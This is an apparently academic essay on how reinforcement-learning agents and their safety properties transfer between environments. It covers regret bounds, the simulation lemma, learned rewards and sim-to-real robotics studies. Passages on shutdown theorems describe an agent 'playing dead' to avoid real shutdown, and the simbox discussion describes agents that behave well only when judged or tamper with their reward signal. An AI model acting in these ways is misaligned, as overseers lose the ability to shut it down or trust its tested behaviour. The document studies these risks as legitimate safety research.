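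Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning settings automatically. It trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although neither the reward nor the discount factor had changed. The tuning procedure copied agents that happened to cooperate because they had better scores when it compared them.

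Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed without outer tuning, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent cannot observe its previous move and usually repeats it, so it mostly experiences cooperating after it has just cooperated and defecting after it has just defected. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. Because they don't, the agent's reward estimates for the two moves can end up almost equal.

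In a source environment where the agent's past moves don't affect later rewards, both Q-learning and a tuned population would learn to take the action with the higher immediate reward, and nobody would notice how they differ. The result also matters to teams that reuse a learner but tune it again in each new environment. Tuning is part of the learning process, so testing the learner without it doesn't show how the two behave together.

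Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article made a reader more interested in its topic and affected how often that kind of reader came back, so some change in the readership was unavoidable. Tuning the recommender with population-based training made it accurate faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, tuning caused more change when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below, so someone testing a weak recommender could have concluded that tuning was harmless. A test on recorded clicks would have missed the problem, because past readers cannot react to new recommendations.

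One remedy moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its investment in the future. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners, although small populations compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in the simulated recommender, so an engineer who had validated it only on the game would have been wrong to rely on it to recommend news.

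## What can be guaranteed before the move?

Few pairs of environments are exactly equivalent, so most arguments made before the move have to rely on weaker results. Each is a theorem with stated conditions, and the engineer has to check whether the target environment meets them.

### A bound for a whole class of environments

Some reinforcement learning algorithms have a regret bound that holds in every environment of a stated class. An engineer who can show that the new environment belongs to that class doesn't need test results from other environments. The bound also covers the learning algorithm, including its mistakes during training.

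Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved a well-known bound of this kind in 2010 for a learner called UCRL2. It keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and reward, and acts as if the most favourable combination were true. It then either collects high reward or gets new data that narrow the ranges.

The class contains all MDPs with S states, A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and diameter D. The diameter measures how hard it is to get around. It is the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs between the two states that are hardest to connect. Regret after T steps is T times the best possible average reward per step, minus the reward the learner collected. With probability at least 1 − δ,

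regret ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

from every starting state. Because of the square root, a run 100 times as long has only a little over 10 times the regret, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The can-collecting robot has two states and three actions. Draining the battery from high to low takes ten searches on average, and refilling it takes one recharge, so D is 10. If the engineer rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and sets δ to 0.05, UCRL2's regret bound is about 1,178 × √(T × ln(20T)). The robot can't lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below T, after about 28 million steps, or 53 years at one decision a minute. UCRL2 would almost certainly learn this task much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

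The bound also limits harm only to the extent that the reward penalizes it. In the office with plentiful cans, a learner with zero regret would still regularly run its battery flat.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The class excludes environments with traps, because their diameter is infinite. Suppose a robot must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a workshop where it gets a reward of 1 on every step. The other leads to a flight of stairs, and a robot that falls down them never gets any reward again. The stairs are behind the left door in one building and the right door in another.

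Any learner that makes a choice picks the left door with some probability q. It falls with probability q in the first building and 1 − q in the second, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. In that building, its expected loss over a million steps is at least 500,000. So no such learner can have a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, in both buildings.

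The guarantee holds again if someone carries the robot back upstairs after a fall, because the fall then delays the robot instead of trapping it. If the rescue takes 500 steps, the diameter is about 500, and the bound grows in proportion to the diameter. If nobody will do this, the engineer has to know where the stairs are before the move.

### Targets outside the class

The bound also fails if the learner's state leaves out something that affects what happens next. Suppose a courier robot always finds a parcel behind whichever of two doors it did not use on its last trip. If its state records only that it is in the hall, a rule that picks the left door with a fixed probability p finds a parcel on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of its trips, which is never more than half. A robot whose state also includes the last door it used can find one every time. The bound doesn't apply to the first robot unless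 the designer adds the last door to its state, so whether the building belongs to the class depends on what the learner observes.

Guarantees for larger problems need stronger assumptions. UCRL2's bound grows with the number of states, so it is useless for a learner that works from camera images. Theorists have proved bounds that don't depend on that number, but Jamieson notes in lecture slides that each relies on a specific assumption about the environment's structure. A general framework in the slides requires that the candidates the learner considers include the true values of the best policy, which theorists call realizability, and that the candidates can make only a limited number of independent kinds of error.

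Realizability can fail in very small cases. If a network estimates the value of room n as w × n, and rooms 1 and 2 both have value 1, no weight w is correct for both rooms. An engineer can seldom check realizability before the move, because it depends on the optimal values in the target environment, which the learner has yet to find.

### Closeness and the simulation lemma

If the target environment resembles the source, the engineer can try to bound the difference between them. The standard tool is Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma, which limits how much a fixed policy's return can change between two environments with the same states, actions and discount factor.

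The lemma measures the difference in transitions by the L1 error. For one state and action, this is the sum of the differences between the two environments' probabilities for each next state. If an action succeeds with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.795 in the other, and otherwise fails, the error is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. Let ε_P be the largest such error for any state and action, ε_R the largest difference in expected reward, and V_max the highest possible return. In the form that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives, the policy's return from any state changes by at most

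ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × V_max / (2(1 − γ))

The second term takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the rewards are identical, and let Δ be the largest gap between the policy's values in the two environments at any state. After one step, the environments may have sent the agent to different states. This costs at most half the range of possible values times the L1 error, a step that *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also uses. Even from the same next state, the values may differ by up to Δ. Both losses lie one step ahead, so the discount factor applies to them:

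Δ ≤ γ × (ε_P × V_max / 2 + Δ)

Solving for Δ gives the second term. With rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 1 / (1 − γ), so at a discount factor of 0.9 the highest return is 10. An L1 error of 0.01 then gives

0.9 × 0.01 × 10 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.45

At a discount factor of 0.99, the highest return is 100 and the bound is 49.5. The same small error can therefore reduce the return by up to 4.5% of its maximum for a short-sighted agent, and by up to half for one with a horizon ten times as long.

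The bound is more pessimistic than it needs to be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that it becomes meaningless at high discount factors, and proves a version that cannot be improved, even in its constants. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever in one environment, but in another has a 0.005 chance of breaking permanently on each step, which is an L1 error of 0.01. Its return is 1 / (1 − γ) in the first environment and 1 / (1 − 0.995γ) in the second. No pair of environments with this error and the same rewards can differ by more, because one can pair their runs so that they agree on each step with a probability of at least 0.995, and they earn the same until they disagree.

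| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Simulation lemma | Largest gap that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The worst case is again a mistake that cannot be undone, this time a rare one.

When the target environment is close to the source, policies keep roughly the same total rewards as well as the same ranking, whereas Alexander and Pedersen's faithful conversions preserve only the ranking. The engineer can also count falls instead of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a frozen policy that has a discounted total of 2 falls in the source environment will have at most 2.45 in a target with an L1 error of 0.01. She can compare that figure with her limit.

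### Where the error figure comes from

The engineer still needs to know that the error is 0.01. She may be able to derive it from manufacturing tolerances. If she has to estimate it from data, she needs about 25,600 attempts at that one state and action to measure a success rate near 0.8 to within 0.005. Those attempts must take place in the target environment, so the argument is no longer entirely a priori.

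The guarantee may not require equal accuracy everywhere. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits. For example, a robot that never enters the cellar is unaffected if the cellar is different.

The L1 error also treats near misses as complete misses. Suppose a robot arm always stops at exactly one point in the source environment and always stops one millimetre away in the target. The two outcomes are different states, so the L1 error is 2, the highest possible, and the lemma is useless. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for predictable environments like these, based on how far apart the next states are. It requires a smooth policy, one whose actions change by at most L_π times any change in the state. It also requires

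γ × L_f × (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_f is the most that one step can magnify a difference in state and action. If steps neither magnify nor shrink differences, L_f is 1. With L_π = 0.1, the left side is 0.99 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the bound just holds. At 0.99 it is 1.089, and there is no bound. A greedy policy that switches abruptly from "left" to "right" isn't smooth, so the bound doesn't cover it at any discount factor.

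Often the engineer also wants to know how much return she loses by keeping the source's best policy instead of finding the target's. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, bound this loss. With identical rewards between 0 and 1 and the same transition error, their formula limits the loss to 1.8 out of a maximum return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99 it gives 198 out of 100, which is more than any policy could lose. To compare real tasks, they have an agent act at random in both environments, train models to predict what happens, and check how badly the source's model predicts the target's data. They warn that random actions may miss the complicated parts of an environment.

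### Why closeness does not cover a learner

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the simulation lemma as a comparison of a single policy in two MDPs. But a learner's policy depends on the data it has seen, so a slight difference between environments can cause it to learn a very different policy.

Suppose a robot has two routes, one past the kitchen and one through a room where a baby sleeps. In the source environment, the reward per trip is 0.501 for the kitchen route and 0.500 for the baby's room. In the target environment, these rewards are swapped. A frozen policy from the source keeps using the kitchen route, and at a discount factor of 0.9 its return falls by only 0.01. A greedy learner that has tried both routes switches to the baby's room for every trip, although its return also barely changes.

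Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe how to treat a learner as a fixed policy by counting its memory as part of the state. The learner then always takes the same action, or draws from the same probabilities, whenever the situation and the contents of its memory are the same. This makes the MDP enormous, since ten adjustable 16-bit numbers multiply the number of states by about 10⁴⁸.

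The simulation lemma applies to this larger MDP, but the engineer has to measure the error on everything that enters the memory, including rewards. In the baby example, 0.500 and 0.501 are different numbers, so the L1 error is 2.

Even if the rewards match exactly, small transition errors add up during training. With an L1 error of 0.01 at every step, the probability that the best-matched pair of training runs still agree is 37% after 200 steps and below 1% after 1,000. To keep the chance of any disagreement under 5% over a million steps, the L1 error would have to be about one ten-millionth. A good learner may well reach the same policy from different data, but showing that it does requires a separate argument about the learner.

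### Agents that accept shutdown

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that lets people shut it down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. In their model, some states are "safe", such as being switched off, and an agent that enters one never leaves it. They call an environment safe if every near-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average. A policy is near-optimal if its value is within ε of the best from every state.

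They measure the distance between environments with a graded version of bisimulation. The distance between a state s in one environment and a state t in the other is

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [ c_R × |R(s, a) − R′(t, a)| + c_T × W(P(s, a), P′(t, a)) ]

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the least work needed to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other, where the work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. This means d is defined in terms of itself, but the definition has a unique solution. If scrubbing works 60% of the time in one kitchen and 59% in another, the kitchens' dirty-plate states are about 0.003 apart when c_R is 0.1 and c_T is 0.9. Two environments are within δ of each other if every state in each is less than δ from some state in the other.

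By the main theorem, for any safe environment with given values of N and ε, there is some positive δ such that, in any environment within δ of the original, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average. The guarantee applies only to new environments where no unsafe state lies within √δ of a safe one.

This result is useful for reuse because it covers every near-optimal policy, whichever learner found it. If an engineer can show that her learner will end up within ε/2 of optimal in the target environment, she gets the shutdown result without testing for it there. However, she needs to show this for every state. A regret bound limits only the total loss, so a learner with low regret may still behave badly in states it rarely visits. The theorem also doesn't cover what the learner does before it is near-optimal. Gunter and colleagues add that it doesn't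 solve goal misgeneralisation, because an agent pursuing another goal needn't be near-optimal for the known reward.

The safe distance δ may be extremely small, and checking it takes a lot of computation. For two environments of 1,000 states each, the worst-case formula implies on the order of 10¹⁶ operations per action in each round of calculation. The definition of safety is also weak. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment "safe" with N equal to a million, although the agent can act without restriction until it is shut down. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and then allows it also counts as safe.

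### Playing dead

The condition that safe states must stand apart from unsafe ones is necessary. Gunter and colleagues take a safe environment and add a state that closely imitates being switched off. There, the agent can choose an action that earns a tiny reward δ and returns it to work with probability δ. They then redirect every route to the real off state into the imitation. The new environment can be as close to the old one as they like, but no near-optimal policy reaches the real off state. With δ = 0.001, the agent stays inactive for 1,000 steps on average, and somebody who watches it for 100 steps has about a 10% chance of seeing it restart.

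Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms that played dead in simulated evolution experiments. After the redirection, no policy can reach the real off state, so the switch is as much at fault as the agent. Their construction therefore shows less about the agent's motives than the comparison suggests.

In a variation that keeps both states, the agent again chooses between them. The real off state is worth 0. If the state the agent escapes to is worth 1, then with δ = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.9 the imitation is worth about 0.019. An optimal agent would choose the imitation for that small gain. A slightly imperfect agent might choose either, so tests of an early version wouldn't show which state a better-trained version would choose.

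For a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input, as a language model's do, Gunter and colleagues also bound how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. The bound depends on how quickly the agent usually shuts down. For an agent with one working state, one off state and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, a sufficiently small change lowers the probability of eventually shutting down by at most 110 times the size of the change. With a 1% chance per step, the factor is 10,100. They measure the size of a change by summing the differences over all states and actions, so small differences add up to a large total in a big environment.

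For a language model, the result requires that inputs in use resemble those in testing, as measured by the model's internal representations. Gunter and colleagues expect this condition to become harder to meet as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use. Its representations of the two will then be further apart, but developers can at least measure that distance. The result also requires a known, fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a learner that will train in the target environment.

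### Rewards learned somewhere else

An engineer may also reuse only the reward function and train a new policy in the target environment. If a designer wrote the reward by hand, its meaning is clear, although its penalties may be the wrong size for the new environment. But developers often infer the reward from data, such as human demonstrations, and several different reward functions may fit the data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines when this ambiguity does harm.

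Suppose people demonstrate how to collect cans in an office where a search finds a can half the time. The true reward is 1 for a search that finds a can and 0 for one that doesn't, which averages 0.5 per search. A reward of −9 for finding a can and 10 for finding nothing also averages 0.5. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so the two can't be distinguished from demonstrations in that office, however many there are. In a second office, a search finds a can 60% of the time. The true average is now 0.6, but the other reward function gives 0.6 × (−9) + 0.4 × 10 = −1.4, and a robot trained on it would learn not to search.

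For any number L at all, somebody could find rewards x and y that satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.6x + 0.4y = L

Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the transition probabilities of the two environments differ, a reward function that fits the source data perfectly can have any expected value in the target. This holds for demonstrations by optimal or Boltzmann-style agents, and for any other data that could be computed from a table of Q-values.

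A mild change can do this much damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the second office had a success rate of 51%, the rewards would have to be −94.5 and 95.5 to produce the same −1.4. Limiting learned rewards to between −10 and 10 ensures that this change shifts the expected reward of one search by at most 0.2.

The ambiguity arises because the reward depends on the state the agent arrives in, and it disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour also avoids it. Somebody who sees one search that finds a can and one that doesn't will prefer the first, which rules out the reward of −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a known pattern of human error, these comparisons determine the reward for every step that is possible in the source. The learned reward then stays correct when the probabilities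 change, as long as every step possible in the target was also possible in the source.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which changes to the environment a reward learned from demonstrations is certain to survive. Within their framework, it isn't guaranteed to survive a change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. It does survive any change in where the agent starts, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. They assume that the agent could reach every state in the source environment. For example, demonstrations give no information about a room that was always locked.

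The discount factor matters because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if the designer uses the same discount factor as the learner. Suppose entering a storeroom gives a reward of −1, and the agent can never leave it. Demonstrators with a discount factor of 0.9 stay out. Their behaviour also fits a reward function that gives −1.9 for entering and then 0.1 on every step inside, since the total discounted reward for entering is still −1.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that total becomes −1.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 8, so a robot trained on this reward function would enter the storeroom.

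An engineer could easily raise the discount factor to suit a faster controller, for example, without thinking of it as a change of task. Skalse and Abate's negative results concern reward functions with exactly the same best policies. They expect small changes in the discount factor or the transitions to have small effects, but leave the proof to later work.

### No free lunch

An argument from optimisation theory seems to rule out guaranteeing transfer in advance. In their 1997 no-free-lunch theorems, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search algorithms that never test the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. If a learner does better than its rivals in some environments, it has to do worse in others, so success in the source environment would be no reason to expect success in the target.

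For example, suppose a building has three doors, each with either a can or nothing behind it, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. A robot opens two different doors. Whatever it finds behind the first, each of the other doors has a can behind it in half of the arrangements that remain possible. Every rule for choosing doors therefore finds one can on average.

The usual reply is that real tasks aren't drawn uniformly from everything imaginable, and the same building shows how little structure is needed for the theorem to stop applying. If the doors are refilled the same way after each visit and the robot may open the same door twice, a robot that returns to a door that had a can, and otherwise tries a new one, finds 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 cans on average over two visits. A robot that never returns still finds 1. The only new assumption is that each door behaves the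 same way over time, which every MDP already assumes. Class-wide regret bounds are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems for the same reason.

The reply establishes that some learners are better than others on the tasks people actually have, but not which ones. An engineer still needs a reason to think that her two environments share the structure her learner relies on. Superficial likeness isn't enough, since the Walker2d program did badly on another simulated walking robot.

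## Does testing in simulation show how a learner will behave in the world?

If an engineer can't show that two environments share the structure her learner relies on, she can try to build a source environment that copies the target. For robots, and for AI systems that might be dangerous in the real world, this is usually a computer simulation. She can then move the trained policy into the real world, or move only the learning algorithm and train again there.

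### A closed world for testing designs

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued for moving mainly the algorithm from simulation to the real world. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn to do roughly anything people can. He thinks developers have to test whether such a system cares about others, and that the real world is too dangerous for those tests.

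He starts from the claim that an agent's character depends on its objective, design and training data. In his view, the goal of building a well-meaning AI and the physics of computing leave developers little choice of objective or design, so they mainly control the agent through its data. A design that would be unsafe if trained on the internet could be harmless if trained in a simulated world without technology. Agents there would have no concept of a computer, so they could not work out that they lived inside one. In most cases, developers would let only test scores out of the simulation.

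Inside this "simbox", many agents grow up together in something like a survival game. Human judges create situations in which one agent's choice matters a great deal to the others, and score that agent for altruism. The agents never receive the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. In the last test, an agent that has won great magical powers, which stand in for advanced technology, must choose between giving up its life to bring back and empower all the others and keeping its power forever at their expense.

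Cannell hopes that many such runs, with larger agents and richer worlds, will show how a design's altruism changes as it scales up. Developers would then train the best design once more, outside the simulation. A project that already needs 50 training runs would need only one more.

The simbox is a source environment for validating a learner, and the real world is the target. The plan normally transfers only the learner, but Cannell would release a whole agent if the expected benefit were large enough for the risk. The trained policy would then transfer too, along with whatever it learned in a simulated world with magic.

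### Systems that rely on transfer

Jessica Taylor, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, asks which AI systems depend on a learner behaving well where nobody can check it. She considers systems with a component that has to be learned because it is too complex to write by hand. The answer depends on whether people can test the behaviour through which the component affects the rest of the system.

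One example is a component that predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking for a short time. Its predictions can be checked by asking the person. Suppose there are ten such predictors, and one of them is always right. The system asks the person whenever the remaining predictors disagree, and drops those that gave a wrong answer. Each answer removes at least one predictor, so the system asks at most nine times, and it never acts on a wrong prediction. It doesn't matter how the predictors work inside, since they influence the system only through answers that anybody could check. Taylor says such a system doesn't rely on transfer learning.

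Now suppose the system needs to predict what the person would say after ten weeks of thought, but developers can check only answers that took up to two weeks. This system relies on transfer learning, because developers have to hope that a predictor that is good at two-week questions is also good at ten-week ones. Taylor is pessimistic about trusting a learner in a domain where nobody can tell whether it is working, though she doesn't consider it hopeless.

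In the worst case, the important behaviour is unlike anything people can test. A model of human values may predict perfectly what people do and still be wrong about what they want. The can-collecting demonstrations are a small example, because they fitted a badly wrong reward function.

Components that people can test directly are safer because people can catch and replace a bad one, whether or not the tests resemble later use. But the tests have to cover everything the system uses. Taylor gives the example of a program that finds values that make a logical formula true. It is easy to check that the values work, but if the system also uses them for something else, some correct solutions may still cause harm.

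Developers of a can-collecting robot built in simulation don't have to assume its behaviour will transfer, because they can count how many cans it collects and how often it needs rescuing in the real office. Nobody can test what an AGI would do with power over the world, so Cannell's plan depends on the magical choice resembling the real one. Defenders usually argue that a simbox doesn't have to copy every real danger, because a design that is altruistic in general will behave well in situations nobody simulated. That argument assumes the tests can identify general altruism, but CoinRun's training levels couldn't distinguish agents that were pursuing the coin from agents that weren't.

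### What a simulated world leaves out

Some behaviour may appear only in large agents. A large agent may find a way to alter parts of itself that its designers assumed were fixed, when a smaller one could not. Cannell proposes to keep scaling up inside the simbox, taking the most promising designs to human level or a little beyond. But he argues that the simulated agents can be contained because they know so little that they stay weak. He says that a genius raised in a village in 400 BC would at best have become a Plato. The same design trained on the internet would be far more capable than anything the developers had tested. They can narrow the gap by giving the simulated agents more knowledge, but this makes the agents harder to contain. Small tests may also fail to predict how larger agents behave, just as a short training run was a poor guide to how often Shen's language model would break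 rules after a longer one.

Simulated agents would also learn a false picture of their place in the world. Their minds run on machines outside their world, so they never come across their own hardware, code or reward signal, as an agent in the real world might. Part of this worry has good replies. For much of history, many people believed that mind and matter were separate, but they could change their minds when they met new evidence, and simulated agents might too. More importantly, the main plan doesn't move the simulated agent into the real world, so the new agent has no false beliefs to unlearn.

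The false picture still weakens the tests. Suppose one design would leave its own reward signal alone, while another would tamper with it given the chance. In a world where no agent can reach the signal, the two could behave identically, and no number of simulated runs would tell them apart. The two versions of the delivery robot were indistinguishable for the same reason until a supervisor began to override them. The test would be possible if the agents were part of the simulated physics, because they could then find and alter themselves. But they would also be much closer to discovering what they are, which Cannell wants to prevent.

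He has another reason to keep the simulated agents from knowing they are being tested. An agent that thinks it is being judged has a motive to behave well whatever its real aims. He also wants to avoid simulated religions in which a god rewards kindness, because the judges could not tell altruism from self-interest. The agent trained in the real world will probably have read about AI testing, so its good behaviour will be harder to interpret than that of the simulated agents.

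If the first real run of a powerful AGI goes badly, it may be impossible to repeat. Cannell treats this as an argument for simulation, since the alternative is to try an untested design, and he points out that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation. This is a good reason not to skip simulated tests. But car makers can compare a simulated crash with a real one, and weapons designers have data from past explosions. There is no comparable record for a powerful AGI before its first run.

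Starting fresh adds its own risk. Cannell expects agents to begin with a selfish drive to increase their own power, because it helps them learn, and to become altruistic later. He compares them to children and warns that their scores will fluctuate, especially early on. The real agent would go through the same selfish phase in the real world. As on the cliff walk, tests of the trained agent can miss harm done during training, so a design chosen because its trained agents are altruistic could still be dangerous early in training. Developers can watch the real run and stop it, or require a safety case, a structured argument that a run is safe, before it starts.

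### Nine agents in a real room and its copy

Nobody can yet measure how well altruism in simulation predicts altruism in the real world. But roboticists can run the same policy in both settings, so their results show how well simulation predicts real behavior when people can check it.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used a version of PPO to train nine navigation agents in simulation. The agents differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings they had trained with. Each had to steer a small wheeled robot around cardboard boxes to a given point. The researchers 3D-scanned a real room to make a simulated copy, then ran every agent 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the copy. The real runs took about 40 hours.

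The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between the agents' success rates in simulation and in reality. It is 1 if the real rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and around 0 if the two have no linear relationship. With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation was only 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but on the real robot their success rates varied widely. Much of the difference came from collisions. The simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stopped. Agents had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts through places where no real robot could go.

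Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation for success rates to 0.844. The rankings improved less. On a stricter score, which counts a success for less if the route is longer than necessary, 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in opposite orders in the simulator and the real room before tuning, and 5 did after.

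The figure of 0.844 is inflated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings using the same nine agents and the same room. Turning off sliding makes physical sense and would probably have helped anyway, but the chosen settings also gave the simulated robot perfectly accurate movements, which no real robot has. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the movement errors was wrong.

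They also published the agents' scores in other simulated buildings, which can be used to check how far the tuning carries over. The table shows how strongly each set of simulated scores correlates with the scores in the real room, using the stricter score. The second row is calculated from the published scores.

| Simulated scenes | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the real room | 0.60 | 0.88 |
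| Other buildings | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Nine agents are too few to show that tuning made the simulator worse at predicting real behavior in general. But tuning improved its predictions only where the simulated scene was a copy of the target, so an engineer who had tuned a simulator on one room would have had no reason to trust its predictions about another.

### The reality gap since 2025

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, for instance in friction or camera images. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A policy that doesn't depend on friction can have a small performance gap even in a simulator that gets friction badly wrong. The simulation lemma bounds the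 performance gap if one can bound the errors in the simulator's transition probabilities, but this is difficult with real machines because batteries deliver less power under load, joints wear out, and people react in ways simulators don't model.

The learner also affects the performance gap, because it searches for whatever earns the most reward, including ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes. A stronger learner may find more of these, so its simulated scores may be less trustworthy than a weaker learner's. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) still lists such exploits as a danger of relying on simulation. It also cites a finding by Truong and colleagues that less detailed simulation can produce better navigation in the real world.

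Newer simulators for robot arms have much higher correlations between simulated and real results. Some are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 between simulated scores and a leaderboard of eight policies tested on real robots, and the match improved as the number of trials grew. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on three tasks, and its simulated and real success rates were nearly equal.

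Success rates in simulation and on a robot can be highly correlated even when they are far apart. If three policies succeed 95%, 85% and 75% of the time in simulation but 45%, 35% and 25% of the time on the robot, the correlation between the two sets of rates is exactly 1. The simulation results are enough to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether it works well enough on the robot.

A different weakness of rank correlation is that it ignores how much misranked policies differ in real performance, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 50% and 48% of the time on real robots. A simulator that ranks the 48% policy above the 50% one has a rank correlation of 0.5, and so does a simulator that makes the much worse mistake of ranking the 50% policy above the 90% one. The paper therefore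 adds a measure that takes each policy's largest real difference in success rate from any policy it was misranked against, then averages these differences across all the policies. The result is 1.3 percentage points for the first mistake and 26.7 for the second.

The conditions of these studies also favour the simulators. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but took its 20 starting positions per task from the range its simulator had been trained on. It concludes only that a policy that does much better in the simulator will probably do better in reality. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on only one task, using three policies, because recreating the other scenes precisely would have been very hard.

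Simulation can also help an engineer decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy's success rate at packing a toy peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. For some other policies, the simulation matched the trend on the robot but not the success rates. Each real success rate came from only 16 to 27 attempts. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, chance typically shifts the result by about 11 percentage points, so part of the mismatch may be noise.

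### Training again on the real machine

These correlations are based on finished policies. Cannell's plan requires evidence about learners, which would come from training the same algorithm from scratch in simulation and in reality and comparing the runs. Such experiments are slow and can be dangerous, so there is little evidence of this kind.

*What, not how* (2020) used one algorithm with the same settings to learn an insertion task in simulation and on a real robot. The simulated learner seemed to need ten times as many episodes, partly because the simulated task was harder. The two set-ups also produced data at different rates, so for each new piece of experience, the learner in simulation trained on only half as much data as the one on the robot. An engineer relying on the simulation would have overestimated the training time, which is a fairly harmless mistake, but a similar mismatch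 could just as easily make a simulated learner look faster or steadier than the real one.

Evidence from a particle accelerator is more favourable to learning from scratch on the real system. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023), many policies trained in simulation did excellently there, but some didn't work at all on the accelerator. Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new setting by fitting a statistical model to the results so far, mostly did about as well on the accelerator as in simulation. It learns its model entirely on the real machine, so it can't carry over errors learned in the simulator. Its design could still be wrong for the real machine, though, and a version tuned to stay close to settings that had already done well did not transfer as easily.

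*From Digital to Physical* (2026) partly tests whether a learner's design carries over from simulation to the world. An AI system developed robot policies in simulation and raised the average success rate on four tasks from 0.53 to 0.64 in simulation and from 0.51 to 0.68 on real robots. In one of the two laboratories, the final training used only real data, but it was fine-tuning rather than training from scratch. The AI system also received feedback from real robots, so the gains don't come from simulation alone.

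Most roboticists would rather keep the weights trained in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from scratch on a real robot as likely to be highly unsafe. The paper reports more than 100 real runs in which SAC, first trained in simulation, continued training on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot and a small race car. Common default settings could destroy the skill learned in simulation during this further training.

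The trouble starts when SAC's value estimates are wrong about the real machine. Suppose the estimates, learned on simulated tyres, are too high for a sharp turn. The next update makes the policy turn more sharply, which takes the car into situations where the estimates are even worse, and the error grows. As and colleagues kept the simulated data but slowed the policy's updates, so that the estimates had time to become more accurate. In their analysis, each update to the estimates multiplies the error by at most a factor q below 1, so at most a fraction q^M of the error remains after M updates. If q is 0.9, up to 90% of the error remains after one update and up to 12% after twenty.

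They also reproduced the collapse in simulation by training an agent and then slightly changing how the simulated car moved. A learner that is stable in an unchanging simulator may still fail when its environment changes. This suggests that engineers could make similar changes in simulation to look for such failures before using the learner in the real world, without putting a real car at risk.

### When the sealed environment is not sealed

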